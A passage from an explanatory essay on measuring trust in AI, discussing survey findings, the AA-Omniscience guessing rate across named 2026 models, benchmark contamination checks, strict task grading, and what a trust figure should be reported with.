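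The choice between them may reverse a result. In the Melbourne survey, people who reported knowing more about AI trusted it more. Verí describes a study by Klein-Avraham and co-authors that instead tested the knowledge of 800 adults in Israel. Participants who knew more about how to evaluate knowledge claims and about AI's role in society trusted generative AI less. The countries and the questions differ, so the comparison isn't exact.

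People who check AI output carefully may report less reliance on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that people who based their decisions on the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more.

### Testing the system without a user

Measures of reliance depend on both the person and the system. A tester who wants to know only whether the system is reliable can ask it questions with known answers, without involving a user.

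Many tests give no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, so a model can raise its score by guessing. AA-Omniscience, launched in November 2025 by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025), subtracts points for wrong answers. Its 6,000 factual questions cover 42 topics in fields such as business, health and law. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

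The test also has a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

In late 2026, this guessing rate varied enormously among leading models. "Effort" here refers to how much computation the model spends before it answers.

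| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

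Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, but one has a guessing rate of 4 percent and the other 59 percent. On the other 500 questions, the first gives 0.04 × 500 = 20 wrong answers and the second gives 0.59 × 500 = 295. The second model's users therefore get almost 15 times as many wrong answers.

A survey question about "AI in general" cannot measure this difference. If users of the cautious model rated their trust in AI at 6 out of 7 and an equal number of users of the other model rated theirs at 3, both groups might be justified, but the published average of 4.5 would describe neither model. The question would also miss changes between versions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

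The guessing rate can also mislead readers who take it for the share of all answers that are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test, with 79 percent of questions right at its maximum setting and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable answered about 12 percent of the questions wrong. Its guessing rate is roughly 57 percent because those 12 points are measured against the 21 percent of questions it did not get right. That rate is about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but there are fewer questions that Fable can't answer correctly. A model that can answer almost nothing correctly can still have a very low guessing rate if it declines nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent.

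Overall rankings can also hide how often a model guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The machine-learning writer Raschka says a low guessing rate counts for only 5 percent of the index. Cutting the rate from 59 to 4 percent would therefore add about 0.05 × 55 ≈ 2.8 points out of 100. That could change a close ranking, but the ranking would not show that one model guesses far more than another.

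Like the Stack Overflow figures, these results need care when compared over time. GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate of 59 percent is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 51 percent, but the two rates alone don't show that OpenAI's newer model guesses more, because Artificial Analysis changed the test between the two results. It removed questions that had become too easy, and it warns that most models have a lower net score on the new version for this reason.

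### What correct answers leave out

All these measures need an answer key, and many uses of AI don't have one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that a personal or moral question may have no single correct answer. A researcher could check the facts in a chatbot's advice about a divorce, but could not score the decision itself. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies use tasks in which people accept or reject one fixed answer, but someone reading a chatbot's five-page report may be right to accept the figures and reject the conclusion. They also found that measures for generative AI remain largely unexplored.

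Agents add a difficulty because the user has to decide what the program may do as well as whether to believe it. Verí looked for a validated test of whether a person can supervise an agent, for example by limiting its permissions, stopping it when a plan goes wrong and checking that it finished the work. Some tests covered parts of this, but none covered all.

The laboratory also differs from daily life in ways that could change the results. In 20 of the 22 reviewed studies, participants were novices, often recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Most of the studies measured reliance in a single session, so they can't show whether people become more careful or more careless after months of use. Researchers also tend to include far more errors than a real product makes. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86 percent accurate, but they selected the reviews so that half of its advice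 was wrong, which gave them enough errors to study. People may stay more alert when half the advice is wrong than when one piece in seven is.

Tests without users have a similar problem, because a good result may not carry over to the work people give a model. Developers may, for example, train their models on published test questions. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' results on public questions with their results on questions it keeps private. The two sets of results were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), which is good evidence that the models had not simply memorised the public questions, but shows only that the scores carry over to similar questions.

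Scores on other kinds of work can be very different, and they depend on how strictly the tester marks. In a September 2026 test on long professional documents, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2 percent. The test gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion that experts have set. If a task has 13 criteria and a model meets each one 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will pass

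0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34, or 34 percent, of the tasks.

A press office could describe that model as 92 percent accurate or as failing two tasks in three.

Users may also dislike a model for reasons that the tests don't cover. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that feedback on the model was mostly negative even though it can solve very hard problems. One complaint was that it struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one commentator's reading of other people's reactions, not a survey.

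Accuracy also covers only part of NIST's list of what makes a system trustworthy. If the company behind a health chatbot sold its users' conversations to advertisers, neither the chatbot's accuracy nor the users' reliance ratios would change. An average can also hide unfairness. If a system is right 97 percent of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 77 percent of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is

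0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95 percent.

Testers can find this gap by reporting results for each group, but privacy and security need separate audits.

### What to state with a trust figure

Anyone who cites a trust figure as evidence about an AI system should state four things:

| What to state | Details that can change the figure |
|---|---|
| The system | Product, version and settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate is 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort. |
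| The task | What people would trust the system to do, and what a mistake would cost them. |
| The question | Exact wording, all the answer options, which answers count as trust, and who answered. |
| An independent measure of performance | Who tested the system, on which cases, how they decided what was correct, and how often it failed. |

The performance measure should cover the same version of the system and the same task as the trust question. A chatbot's high score on a general knowledge test would not justify people's trust in its advice about medicines. The measure also has to come from a source other than users' opinions, such as expert grading, crash reports or a test with known answers.

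A report that met these conditions might read as follows, with invented numbers: "We surveyed 1,200 adults who had asked version 3 of the assistant about medicines in the past month. Of these, 62 percent were at least somewhat willing to act on its answers. Pharmacists graded a random sample of 500 of the answers without knowing their source and found a potentially harmful error in 7 percent." With a sample of that size, the true error rate is likely to be roughly 5 to 9 percent. Readers can decide whether that is low enough for advice about medicines, and they may well conclude that 62 percent is too many people willing to act on the answers.

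Even this report would not show whether people act on the right answers. To find that out, the researchers would have to record users' decisions about individual answers and calculate ratios like Anna's and Ben's. The report would also support only a claim about accuracy, not about trustworthiness as a whole.

Often nobody has measured performance on the task in question. The writer should then say so and limit the claim to what people think.
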